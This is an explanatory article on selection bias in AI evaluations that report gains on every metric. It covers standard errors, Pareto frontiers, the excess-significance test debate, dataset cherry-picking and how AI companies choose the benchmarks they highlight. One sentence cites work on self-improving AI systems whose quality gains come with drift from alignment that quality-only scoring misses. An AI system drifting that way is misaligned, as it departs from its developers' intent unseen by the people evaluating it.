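# Selection Bias and Hidden Trade-offs in AI Evaluations That Report Gains on Every Metric

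## What it means to improve on every metric

Most published evaluations of AI systems score a new model or method on a set of tasks and compare it in a table with an older one or a rival. Often the new system has the better score in every row. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, called the model state of the art (ahead of every other system on current tests) in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. A uniform gain is a result in which the new system beats the old one on every reported measure. It can reflect a real and general improvement, but several other things produce the same table, and a reader who has only the table usually can't tell which happened.

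### How a comparison is made

A metric is a number that scores one aspect of a system's behaviour, such as the share of questions it answers correctly. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different people can run the same test on different systems. The tasks stand in for some broader ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, gives GSM8K as an example. GSM8K uses grade-school word problems to test multi-step mathematical reasoning, and its metric counts answers that exactly match the correct one.

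The baseline is the system or method against which evaluators measure the gain. It may be a competitor's model, last year's version, or the same model without the new technique. Unless a field has an obvious leader, evaluators choose the competing systems themselves, and they usually rerun them too, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out. When they do, they produce the scores for both the baseline and the new system.

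The protocol is everything the evaluators fix for the evaluation: tasks, metrics, baselines, prompts, settings, number of runs and the rules for what to report. Some choices that look like technicalities can affect the results. Many current models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and more reasoning generally raises both the score and the cost, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

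Suppose a team trains a chat assistant in a new way, then uses six benchmarks of 400 tasks each to compare it with the same assistant without that training. Each answer passes or fails, and the score on each benchmark is the percentage of answers that pass. An LLM judge (a language model that scores other models' outputs) decides whether summaries pass.

| Metric | Baseline | New method | Gain | Standard error of the gain |
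|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved | 62.0 | 64.5 | +2.5 | 2.4 |
| Programming tasks passed | 48.0 | 49.5 | +1.5 | 2.5 |
| Factual questions correct | 71.0 | 72.0 | +1.0 | 2.3 |
| Instructions followed | 80.0 | 83.0 | +3.0 | 2.0 |
| Reading questions correct | 85.0 | 85.5 | +0.5 | 1.8 |
| Summaries the judge accepts | 66.0 | 70.0 | +4.0 | 2.4 |

The last column concerns chance. In the first row, the new method solved 258 problems and the baseline solved 248. A model may answer the same question differently on another run, and the 400 questions are only a sample of those the team could have asked. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates the effect of sampling questions with an example in which one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if neither model changes its answers, the number that a model with a 50% success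 rate gets right varies by about 5 from one set of 100 questions to the next, so a lead of 2 is very weak evidence that the second model is better.

The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. For a pass-or-fail score with success rate *p* on *N* questions it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), which for the baseline's mathematics score gives √(0.62 × 0.38/400), or 2.4 percentage points. A gain involves two scores, and independent errors would make its standard error about √2 times that of a single score. Here part of the error cancels, because both systems answered the same questions and tend to miss the same ones. Wang compared pairs of models question by question on many benchmarks and found that the standard error of the gain is usually close to that of a single score. The table uses this rule of thumb. By the usual convention, a gain has to be about twice its standard error before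 chance stops being a plausible explanation, and none of the six gains is that large. Whether the six together are more convincing than one depends on how independent their errors are.

Averaging over repeated runs reduces the error from varying answers, but not the error from the choice of questions. How much the second error matters depends on the claim. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. A difference between two models can be reliable on the 400 questions but not on the wider set, which is usually what people want to know about.

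Published comparisons often leave all this out. Bean and colleagues found that 16% of the benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) urged developers to report standard errors for scores and for the differences between models. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for this purpose, reports that researchers still mostly treat scores as exact, although two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. The omission matters because many reported gains are small. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) collected 60 headline improvements on benchmarks with an LLM judge and converted them to a scale from 0 to 5. The median improvement was 0.28 points, smaller than every noise floor (roughly, the smallest gap that stands out from chance) in the study.

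### Three readings of the same sentence

Even if chance played no part and the six gains are exact, "the new method is better on every metric" can mean three different things.

It can mean every metric reported. Anyone can confirm that by looking at the table.

Improving on every metric can mean improving on every metric measured. If the team also ran a translation benchmark, where the score fell from 74.0 to 72.5, and left it out for lack of space, the claim would still be true of the reported metrics but false of all those measured. The published table would not show the difference.

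Improving on every metric can also mean improving on everything that matters, whether or not anyone measured it. Suppose the new training makes the assistant write longer answers, and the average wait goes from two seconds to five. If nobody on the team timed the answers, all the scores still hold, including translation, but a user who needs quick answers is worse off.

Only the claim about everything that matters amounts to claiming a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes at least one thing that matters better and nothing that matters worse. The term comes from welfare economics, where it describes a change that leaves someone better off and no one worse off. A uniform gain doesn't establish a Pareto improvement, as the five-second wait shows. A technique that helps with programming and leaves everything else alone is a Pareto improvement without a uniform gain, even though chance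 will probably push one of the other scores slightly below the baseline.

What matters also depends on who uses the system. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mentions software for screening job applicants, where one employer cares most about not missing strong candidates and another about filtering out weak ones. A change that lets through more candidates of both kinds helps the first employer but hurts the second. A table of metrics shows this trade-off only if the evaluators scored both aspects. The same guidance asks evaluators to state which aspects they have excluded. It also warns that automatic scoring draws them towards qualities a machine can easily score, so the aspects missing from a table are unlikely to be a random sample of what matters.

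GPT-6 Astra shows why gains on reported metrics don't establish a gain on every metric that matters. OpenAI reported that it was both more accurate and faster than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in simulations on a computer-use benchmark, scoring 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These results are more informative than scores alone because they include time. But the technology journalist 李 (2026), in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*, put the new model's price per token (a fragment of text) at 2.5 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The cost per task may rise by less than that if the new model needs fewer tokens, but a customer who cares about cost can't tell from the benchmark scores whether it is a Pareto improvement.

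### The Pareto frontier

For some systems, but not all, improving one respect means making another worse. Some readers assume this is always true, so they distrust any results table without losses. One system dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect that matters and better in at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of attainable systems that no other attainable system dominates.

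Take three systems and two aspects, accuracy and cost. P gets 80% of tasks right at 10 cents each, Q gets 70% right at 4 cents, and R gets 68% right at 6 cents. Q dominates R because it is more accurate and cheaper. Neither P nor Q dominates the other, so if these three are all that anyone can build, P and Q form the frontier. Switching from R to Q improves both aspects, but switching from Q to P improves accuracy and costs more money. In general, only systems inside the frontier can improve on every aspect at once. Real systems can be inside it for many reasons, such as a bug in the training code or a batch of bad data, and fixing either may well raise every score without a loss anywhere else.

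The frontier also moves when a new method makes new combinations attainable. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised better results with fewer tokens. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis then ran its own tests, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that the smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, matched GPT-6 Astra on the company's combined index at about 15% of the cost per task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, at a token price 20% lower. Within three months of its release, GPT-6 Astra was well inside the frontier for score and cost. Public charts of this frontier cover only existing models, so a model on the charted frontier may still have room to improve on both axes.

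Whether a method improves on every metric depends on which metrics are listed. If response time is added to the invented example, the new method no longer dominates its baseline, because each is better at something. Outside tests with finer divisions have the same effect. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven domains but called it bad at software engineering, one of the eleven. That doesn't contradict OpenAI's comparison with its own earlier models, but it means that leading overall and leading in every domain are separate claims.

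A missing aspect can matter much more than a few seconds' wait. *SAHOO* (2026), which proposes safeguards for AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, describes a frontier on which any further gain in output quality requires more drift away from alignment (behaving as the system's developers intend). An evaluator who scored only quality would count such a gain as progress and miss the added drift.

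### What could have produced the table

Between leading models, a clean sweep is not the normal result. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards and asked on what share of the datasets the model with the better average actually won. Depending on the leaderboard, the mean share ran from 54% to 75%. Those are pairs of separately built models, and a method set against its own starting point could well behave differently. Even so, a table with no losses calls for an explanation, and for the invented one there are six candidates:

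- The new training really did improve the assistant, either in some ability that all six benchmarks draw on or in several abilities at once.
- The team ran more than six benchmarks and reported those on which the new method came out ahead.
- The team trained many versions of the new method and reported the one with the best scores, which owe part of their height to luck.
- A single error in the comparison, such as a poor prompt for the baseline, raised all six gains together.
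- The six metrics overlap so heavily that they amount to one or two measurements, and the table repeats one result several times.
- The new method paid for its gains with something outside the protocol, such as speed, running cost or safety.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. The training might add one point on every benchmark, choosing the luckiest version might add another, and longer answers might raise the LLM judge's scores while slowing the assistant down. The improvement would then be real, but it would be smaller than it looks and involve a trade-off in speed. Similarly, a reader who discovers the missing translation benchmark can conclude that the team selected its results, but not that the method is useless.

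None of the six requires dishonesty. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argued, about statistics in psychology, that a researcher who runs a single reasonable analysis can still have a selection problem if different data would have led to a different, equally reasonable analysis. In the invented example, the team checks the reference translations only because the translation score fell, finds that some are poor, and drops the benchmark.

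Developers can also select among prompts. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and similar uses, and found that most had reported scores above the same model's median score across plausible prompts. A developer may simply have published the prompt that worked best during development.

Evaluators can also choose a poor baseline without intending to mislead. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) describes how Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with the scores OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 in March 2023, although newer and better versions of GPT-4 were already available. Anthropic's report mentioned higher scores from other researchers in a footnote, and Chan did not think the choice unreasonable. OpenAI often updated its models without publishing new benchmark scores, which left outsiders with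 the old ones.

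## How likely uniform gains are with and without a real improvement

People who distrust a results table without losses usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Any fair measurement contains chance error.
2. Chance error should push some scores below the baseline, even when the new system is better.
3. No score in the table is below the baseline.
4. So something filtered the results before they reached the reader.

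Suspicion of unanimous agreement is old. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) cites a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a defendant in a capital case went free if every judge voted to condemn.

The case for suspecting a benchmark table that shows only gains depends almost entirely on the claim that chance should produce some losses. Whether it should depends on how large the true gains are compared with their standard errors, and on whether the errors are independent.

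### Ten metrics with independent errors

If a new method changes nothing, each score is as likely to rise as to fall, ignoring ties. In a table of ten metrics with independent errors, the probability that all ten rise is then (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

If the method truly raises every metric by one standard error, a measured gain is positive unless chance lowers it by more than one standard error, so each score rises with probability 0.84. All ten rise with probability 0.84¹⁰, or about 0.18, so this method will show at least one loss about 82% of the time even though it is better on all ten metrics. If the true gains are two standard errors each, every score rises with probability 0.977 and all ten rise with probability 0.79. In general, with *n* metrics and a true gain of *d* standard errors on each, the probability that all of them rise is Φ(*d*)ⁿ, where Φ(*d*) is the chance that a standard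 normal variable is below *d*.

*Too True to be Bad* (Lakens and Etz, 2017) gives a rule for sets of psychology experiments that also applies to metrics. Out of *n* results, *n* successes is the most likely count only if each result has a probability of success above *n*/(*n* + 1). For ten metrics that probability is 10/11, which requires a true gain of about 1.3 standard errors on each. If the true gains are smaller, the most likely number of losses is at least one.

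Gains on all ten metrics are still very strong evidence of improvement, provided that the errors are independent and the team reported everything it measured. The likelihood ratio is the probability of these results if the method works divided by their probability if it doesn't. For true gains of one standard error, the ratio is 0.18 divided by 1/1,024, or about 180, and for two standard errors it is about 810. Lakens and Etz mention benchmarks of 8 for moderately strong evidence and 32 for strong evidence.

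A table with a loss can also be strong evidence of a real improvement. Nine gains and one loss are about 34 times as likely if every metric has a true gain of one standard error as if nothing changed. Eight gains and two losses are about 6 times as likely. Lakens and Etz make the same point about experiments. If six studies each have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, finding an effect in exactly three of them is still 38 times as likely if the effect is real as if it isn't.

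### Errors that move together

Errors in a benchmark table are rarely independent. Although each benchmark has its own questions, a lucky training run can raise scores on all of them, and some metrics overlap in what they measure. The section "Metrics that measure the same thing" explains why these metrics overlap and how to count them.

Suppose the errors in any two of the ten gains have a correlation of 0.9. One way to picture this is to build each error from a large part common to all ten metrics and a small part of its own. The common part then mostly decides whether the whole table goes up or down. The probabilities that all ten scores rise become:

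| True gain on each metric | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.31 |
| One standard error | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Two standard errors | 0.79 | 0.94 |

With no real change, about three tables in ten now show a uniform gain and just as many show a uniform loss, so a uniform gain can appear without anyone hiding results. A uniform gain is also much weaker evidence that the method works, as the likelihood ratio for gains of one standard error falls from about 180 to 2.3.

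When metrics are correlated, multiplying ten probabilities together as if the metrics were independent overstates both the evidence for a real improvement and the evidence that the results were filtered.

### Showing only the gains

If errors are again independent and the method does nothing, a team that measures 20 metrics can publish a table of ten gains whenever at least ten of the 20 rise, which happens 59% of the time. With 30 metrics, the chance is 98%. If the team measures only ten, the chance that all ten rise is 1 in 1,024, but the published table looks the same in each case.

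If the method truly adds one standard error to every metric, the team will almost always find ten gains among the 20. The likelihood ratio is about 1/0.59, or 1.7, so a reader who knows the team worked this way learns very little from the ten rows.

A reader who doesn't know how the team worked can use the same numbers to judge how suspicious to be of a table of ten gains. Suppose first that the team measured ten metrics, reported them all, and had true gains of one standard error. The probability of such a table is then 0.18. If instead the method does nothing and the team picked ten gains out of 20 metrics, the probability is 0.59, so the table is about three times as likely under selective reporting. With true gains of two standard errors, the probability under full reporting rises to 0.79, and the table becomes slightly more likely under full reporting than under selection. Neither ratio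 is large enough to establish whether the team selected its results. The reader's existing beliefs about the team, and about how often such methods work, matter as much as the absence of losses.

Looser forms of selection weaken the evidence in the same way. Lakens and Etz describe an experiment with a 70% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% false-alarm rate, which makes a positive result 14 times as likely when the effect is real as when it is not. If flexible analysis raises the false-alarm rate to 50%, it also raises the chance of detection to 97%, and the ratio falls to 1.94.

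### When more gains are weaker evidence

A hidden fault shared by all the measurements can remove losses from a table, as filtering can. Gunn and colleagues analyse what happens when there is a small chance of such a fault. They imagine a Roman pot, found in Britain, that is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element gives the right origin 70% of the time. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element to their clay, and those pots test as British 90% of the time wherever they were made.

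The first few positive results raise the probability of a British origin, to about 95% after five, but further positives lower it. An ordinary British pot should fail the test now and then, so a very long run of positives points to a pot with the additive, on which the test is useless. After 20 positives in a row, their formula gives a probability of about 62%, which eventually falls to 50%, where it started.

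They find the same pattern in police line-ups. Using error rates from eyewitness experiments, they calculate that if one line-up in 10,000 is biased towards the suspect, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

A mistake in running the baseline could make a method appear to improve on every benchmark. Suppose 1% of comparisons contain such a mistake, whether or not the method works, and the errors are otherwise independent. For true gains of one standard error, the likelihood ratio for ten gains out of ten then drops from about 180 to 17. For twenty gains out of twenty, it is only 4. Nine gains and one loss still have a ratio of 34, twice that of ten gains out of ten, because the loss rules out a mistake that raises every score.

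The 1% is invented, and with a smaller figure the turning point would come at a longer table. But the example shows a gap in the suspicion argument. Even if ten honest measurements would have included a loss, a reader can't conclude that someone dropped the losses, because a mistake shared by all the measurements could also have prevented them.

### The test for excess significance

Statisticians in medicine turned the suspicion argument into a formal test. John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos published it in 2007 in *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings*. It counts statistically significant results, meaning results that chance alone would rarely produce (by convention, less than 5% of the time), and compares the count with the number to expect. It relies on a study's power, which is the probability that the study gets a significant result if the effect has a given size.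 The steps are:

1. Estimate the size of the effect from the reported studies.
2. Calculate each study's power to detect an effect of that size, given its number of participants.
3. Add up the powers. The sum is the expected number of significant results.
4. Calculate the probability of getting at least as many significant results as the studies reported. If every study was significant, this is simply the product of the powers.
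5. If the probability is below a threshold, usually 0.1, conclude that there are too many significant results.

Ioannidis and Trikalinos tried the test on eight large meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier clinical trials, and found a clear or possible excess in six. They warned that the test has little power when a question has few studies, and suggested applying it across whole fields.

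The psychologist Gregory Francis applied it to single papers instead. His *Replication, statistical consistency, and publication bias* (2013) examines a paper by Topolinski and Sparenberg, who reported that clockwise movement makes people more open to novelty. In one experiment, people who took jellybeans from a tray that turned clockwise chose more unusual flavours than people whose tray turned the other way. All four of the paper's studies supported the theory. Francis estimated their powers from the reported effects as 0.573, 0.526, 0.514 and 0.503, so each study had about an even chance of success. The chance that all four would succeed is the product of these powers, 0.078. Because this is below 0.1, Francis concluded that Topolinski and Sparenberg had either left something out or run the studies improperly.

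The calculation can't distinguish between those two. Researchers can also get too many significant results by adding participants until a result becomes significant. In Francis's simulations of that practice, for most effect sizes, nearly 40% of sets of five experiments failed the test, although no experiment was missing.

Francis ran the test on simulated sets of ten experiments, each with a power of about 0.5. Of the 1,000 complete sets, 5 failed, compared with 85 of the 996 sets from which he had removed every nonsignificant experiment. A failure is therefore about 17 times as likely in a filtered set as in a complete one, but more than 90% of the filtered sets still passed. They passed because the remaining experiments have inflated effects, which raise the estimates of power and make a string of successes look normal. With the true effect size, which researchers almost never know, 84%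 of the filtered sets would have failed.

We can do a similar calculation for the invented table of six gains from the previous section. The test usually counts significant gains, but this table has none, so we can count gains of any size instead. If the six measured gains were exactly the true ones and the errors were independent, a repeat of the evaluation on fresh questions would show 4.7 gains on average, and would show all six with probability 0.22. That is above 0.1, so the table passes. If the team chose those six from a longer list, though, the gains are probably inflated and the 0.22 is too high.

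### What a failed test proves

Uri Simonsohn, who studies research methods, argued in *It Does Not Follow* (2012) that Francis's critiques of individual papers used faulty logic and were unfair to the authors they targeted. The main objection is that showing some filtering doesn't show that the reported effect is false, or even that the filtering matters much.

Francis restates one of Simonsohn's examples with numbers. In it, 100 published experiments each have a power of 0.97, and all produce significant results. The probability of that is 0.97¹⁰⁰, just under 0.05, so the set fails the test. But only three nonsignificant results were expected. Someone may have hidden three failures out of about a hundred, which would hardly change anyone's view of the effect.

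Others agreed with at least part of this. When Simonsohn circulated a draft on a mailing list, in the thread *The Greg Francis critiques* (2012), the methodologist Jelte Wicherts wrote that the test shows that a set of studies has a problem but not how much the problem biases the average effect. The test therefore can't show whether a finding is a false positive.

Francis accepts that a failed test doesn't make an effect false, but points out that a reader of those 100 significant results doesn't know that only three failures went unpublished. The same results could come from an effect slightly smaller than reported with 5 unpublished failures, from an effect half as large with 103, or from no effect at all with 67, if bad research practices had raised the false-alarm rate to 60%. Since nobody can tell from the published results which of these happened, Francis would set all 100 aside until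 their authors, who have the burden of proof, provide unbiased evidence.

This goes too far as a general rule. Discarding the results treats the 5 missing failures and the 103 as equally plausible, when a reader can often judge which is more likely, for example from how expensive the experiments were to run. But Francis is right that the number of missing failures matters and that the test doesn't reveal it. One of the disputed cases suggests that disclosing the missing results is a better remedy than discarding the published ones. After Francis criticised a paper by Balcetis and Dunning with five successful experiments, they disclosed a sixth that had narrowly missed significance. Adding it raised the probability from below the threshold to 0.2, which made the complete record more credible than the published one.

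Simonsohn also accused Francis of cherry-picking, because nearly all the published critiques were of papers that had failed the test. Francis conceded the selection but argued that it affects only what readers can infer about how common the problem is, not the result for any one paper. That seems right about the calculation for each paper, but a critic with enough papers to choose from will find some that fail by luck. Francis later tested every article with four or more experiments in *Psychological Science* from 2009 to 2012, and 82% failed. Van Boxtel and Koch, whose own article was among them, replied in *Reevaluating excess success in psychological science* (2016) that the outcome depends on which experiments and significance tests the critic includes, and that Francis had included the wrong ones in their case.

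Etz (2014), in *Should we buy what Greg Francis is selling?*, relays a point from the statistician Valen Johnson that results from the same underlying data aren't independent, so multiplying their probabilities can give a badly wrong answer. Benchmark tables normally have this problem because every row scores the same two models.

The other objection concerns when researchers stop. In *The TES Challenge to Greg Francis* (2015), Morey simulated a million sets of studies with a power of 0.5, in which researchers kept going until their first nonsignificant result and published everything. Under the test, a set of five should have an average of 2.5 nonsignificant results, but every set of five had exactly one. Francis answered in the comments that the sets of five were a selection from about two million simulated studies, half of which were significant, as expected at that power. Both are right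 about their own question, but a reader of a single paper is in the position Morey describes. If a team adds benchmarks one at a time and stops at the first loss, any ten-row table it produces will have nine gains and one loss, even if the method does nothing and the team hides nothing.

### When a table without losses is unsurprising

The weak point of the suspicion argument is the claim that chance should have produced some losses. It fails in three situations.

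Uniform gains are likely when the true gains are large relative to their standard errors. For ten metrics with independent errors, the probability of a uniform gain is 95% once each true gain reaches about 2.6 standard errors. On a benchmark of 400 questions with a standard error of 2.4 points, this requires a gain of about 6 points. With 10,000 questions, the standard error would be a fifth as large, and a gain of 1.3 points would be enough. A small gain on a large benchmark can therefore be less likely to be reversed by chance than a larger gain on a small benchmark.

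The claim also fails when errors are strongly correlated, even if the real gains are small or absent. Chance then moves the scores together, so it tends to produce gains on every metric or losses on every metric.

A poor baseline, such as a model trained on bad data, leaves room for large gains on every metric, so a loss on any of them would be surprising. There is usually less room for gains between two leading models. Even if the better model wins 75% of the time, the top of Oh's range, it would win all of ten independent comparisons only about 6% of the time.

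When a long table shows only small gains over a strong baseline, on benchmarks that have little in common, the absence of losses needs an explanation beyond a modest real improvement. The most useful thing to find out is how many benchmarks the team ran.

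## Choosing which tasks and datasets to report

A reader can rarely find out how many benchmarks a team ran. Most people would say the team in the invented example was cherry-picking when it dropped the translation benchmark. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, for any "deliberate or random" selection of a few datasets that may not represent the wider range. The broad definition suits a reader who has only the table, because an unrepresentative set of tasks is misleading however the team chose it.

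### Deliberate choice, convenience and custom

In selective reporting, a team deliberately chooses which results to show after seeing them. A team can also end up with a favourable set of tasks without having seen any results.

Researchers sometimes leave out datasets for convenience, because they lack time, computing power or space on the page. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) describes a large public collection of time series (sequences of measurements, such as heartbeats) used to test classification methods. Many papers use only part of the collection. When researchers give a reason at all, it is typically lack of space, which Dau and colleagues reject because a single scatter plot can summarise any number of datasets. They accept one team's explanation that it used 17 datasets with relatively few cases because its algorithm was slow. Even so, that team's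 results may not apply to larger datasets.

Authors often use the benchmarks that earlier papers used, partly because reviewers complain when a familiar one is missing. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) examined the papers on improving pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations and found that all of them used GLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Seven of the eight require a model to relate two or more pieces of text, which suits Transformers, the design behind most language models. Custom can therefore favour one family of models for years without anyone hiding a result. Similarly, in forecasting, a model named Informer was released with a new group of datasets, and developers of later models tested on those datasets too.

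The published table looks the same in all these cases. Dau and colleagues say that an outsider can't know whether authors chose their datasets before or after computing the results. From about 2006 to 2011, the archive's maintainers gave access only to people who informally pledged to test on every dataset. Some used a subset anyway, and Dau and colleagues suspect that a few of them didn't cite the archive to avoid drawing attention to the omission. A dated list of tasks, fixed before anyone runs the new method, would rule out deliberate choice after the fact, but not selection by convenience or custom.

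### A useless method that wins on twenty datasets

Dau and colleagues also showed how much selection can affect reported results. They used real results to write a passage from an imaginary paper about a new measure of similarity between time series. The classifier in the passage gives a new series the label of the most similar training example. The baseline measures similarity by Euclidean distance, which compares two series point by point. The new measure, FQT, had a lower error rate on all 20 datasets in the table, by 0.8 to 6.8 percentage points.

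FQT stands for First Quarter Truncation. It throws away the first 25% of every series and then computes the ordinary Euclidean distance.

In this imaginary example, the archive had 85 datasets at the time. If we count a drop in error rate of at least one percentage point as a win, FQT wins on 19 datasets and loses or draws on 66. The losses are generally larger than the wins, and on one dataset of medical images the error rate rises by 23 points. The table of 20 datasets contains all 19 wins and one gain of 0.8 points, so it includes nearly every result that favoured FQT.

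It is a mistake to assume from that table that the other 65 datasets would give similar results. A check of the code would find no errors, because every number is correct and both methods used the same classifier and the same split into training and test data.

Dau and colleagues admit that a real paper would have to explain FQT, and that readers would then see it is too crude to be useful. But they point out that many algorithms are slightly better than a baseline on a few datasets and much worse on most, and that some of these would sound plausible. The demonstration shows that choosing which datasets to report can make a bad method appear to beat the baseline on all of them, but it doesn't show how often researchers do this.

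### How many methods could look best

FQT had only one baseline to beat. It should be harder to make a method look better than a whole field of rivals. Roque and colleagues measured how much harder, using forecasting methods that predict the next values of a time series. They compared 13 methods, seven of them classical statistical ones and six based on neural networks, on 13 datasets that papers in the field commonly use. Their error measure takes the gap between the forecast and the true value, divides it by the average size of the two, and averages the result over all forecasts. The procedure was:

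1. Rank all the methods by their error on the full collection of datasets.
2. Take every possible subset of a given size and rank the methods again on each one.
3. For each method, find the subsets on which it ranks highest.
4. Repeat this for larger subsets and see how the rankings change.

Papers that introduce such methods typically report three to six datasets. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13. (The paper's list of datasets has 14 rows, which would make it 1,001.) Six of the 13 methods (46%) came first on at least one set of four, and ten (77%) came in the top three on at least one. With three datasets, the shares rise to 54% and 92%. With six, 77% of the methods could still appear in the top three. Roque and colleagues estimate that going from three datasets to six reduces the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

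Some methods gain much more from dataset selection than others. The two with the best median rank were NHITS, a neural network, and ETS, a classical method that smooths past values. ETS was fairly steady, apart from one dataset on which it came twelfth. Informer and TCN, also neural networks, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. Yet a developer could present Informer as the best method on up to five chosen datasets, and TCN on up to six.

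The 46% is the share of methods that rank first on at least one set of four datasets, so it applies to a developer who has all the results and searches through them. It isn't the chance that an ordinary paper names the wrong winner, which would depend on how many of the 715 sets favour each method and on how authors choose datasets. Methods are ranked by their error over the whole set, so a method can come first and still lose to a rival on one of the four datasets. Fewer methods could beat all 12 rivals on every dataset in a set.

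Dehghani and colleagues did a similar exercise with language models. They ranked more than 55 models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks from SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE with eight tasks. Six models came first on at least one set. That is about one model in nine, far below the 46% for forecasting, partly because each model had more than 50 competitors. The order just below first place was less stable, and the top three differed across almost 60 of the 70 sets.

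An average can also hide how few tasks the top model wins. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs, Dehghani and colleagues list the winners on five tasks. Four models won at least one task, and the model with the best overall score won none.

Dehghani and colleagues call this dependence on the choice of tasks the benchmark lottery. A method's reputation depends partly on whether it happens to suit the tasks its field has adopted. They describe the opposite problem, which they call rigging the lottery, in fields without agreed tasks. Researchers working on recommender systems, which suggest products or films, choose their own datasets, metrics and ways of dividing the data, and may unknowingly choose a setup that suits their model. With a standard benchmark, the benchmark's designer makes these choices instead of the method's developer, usually before the method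 exists.

### Why a longer table may not help

*A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (Komiyama and Maehara, 2018) shows that requiring results on more datasets to prevent cherry-picking can make it easier to make a false claim if the developer can choose from a large enough pool.

Suppose a new method has no real effect on any dataset, and its developer tests it on *N* datasets and publishes only the best result. If the results are independent, the chance that the published one is a significant gain at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95ᴺ, or 64% for 20 datasets.

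If the developer publishes only the best ten of 30 results, their average gain counts as significant when it exceeds 1.645/√10, or 0.52. But the top third of a standard normal distribution averages about 1.1, so a useless method will nearly always pass. If the developer publishes the best 100 of 300, the average gain is still about 1.1, while the threshold falls to 0.16. The test becomes easier to pass because it treats the 100 results as a fair sample, and a larger fair sample would be stronger evidence.

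This is compatible with the finding that six datasets are safer than three, because the two studies treated the pool of available datasets differently. Roque and colleagues kept the pool at 13 datasets, so a developer who has to report six must report almost half of them. Komiyama and Maehara let the pool grow with the number of datasets reported. The scope for selection depends mainly on the share of available datasets that the developer reports, so six out of six can be better evidence than 20 out of 85.

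Komiyama and Maehara also tried this on real data. They compared two standard ways of sorting cases into two classes on 66 public datasets. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, were better on average than logistic regression, a much simpler method. But on the five datasets most favourable to logistic regression, the simpler method appeared significantly better, with a *p*-value of 0.0026. (The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the two methods were equally good and nobody had selected the datasets.)

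To catch this, they propose an inspector who draws datasets at random from the same pool, runs both methods on them, and compares the average gain with the published one. With gains measured in standard deviations, the test statistic is

*Z* = (published average − inspector's average) / √(1/*N*ₚ + 1/*N*ᵢ),

where *N*ₚ and *N*ᵢ are the numbers of published and inspected datasets. A large *Z* means that the published gains are too high to be typical of the pool. With only five datasets, the inspector detected the selection in 959 of 1,000 trials.

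The inspector doesn't need to know how many datasets the developer tried, which outsiders usually don't know. But someone has to define the pool of datasets, and the inspector must be able to run both systems. The selection in this example was also about as extreme as possible. A developer who dropped only the two or three worst results would be much harder to catch with five datasets.

### What AI companies show

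Companies announcing AI models can choose from hundreds of benchmarks. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded the benchmarks that 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. They found 231 different benchmarks, of which 146 (63%) appeared in only one developer's announcements and 89 (39%) appeared in only one release. The most common benchmark, a mathematics competition known as AIME 2025, appeared in 47% of the releases, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16%. Two companies' announcements will often have few benchmarks in common.

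Developers also varied in what they said a benchmark measures. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of programming, but only 54% of announcements presented it that way. Some called it a test of reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Loose labels give developers even more scores to choose from, because a company that wants to show progress in reasoning can report a programming score. 36 of the benchmarks were also created at least partly by a developer that used them to test its own models.

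None of the 231 benchmarks tested safety, for example whether a model reproduces social biases or obeys malicious instructions hidden in a document. Companies usually report such results in model cards, the technical documents that accompany a release, which Baack and colleagues deliberately left out. Their finding therefore describes what companies advertise, and companies may still have run safety tests.

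These counts don't show that companies hid bad scores, because nobody outside a company knows which other benchmarks it ran. Much of the variety could have an innocent explanation, since an image model and a programming model need different tests, and new abilities need new ones. All 12 benchmarks of strategic planning in the data date from 2025. Baack and colleagues conclude that companies now use benchmarks in announcements more to tell a story of progress than to measure it. The lack of shared benchmarks supports their point about measurement, but the counts alone don't show what companies intended.

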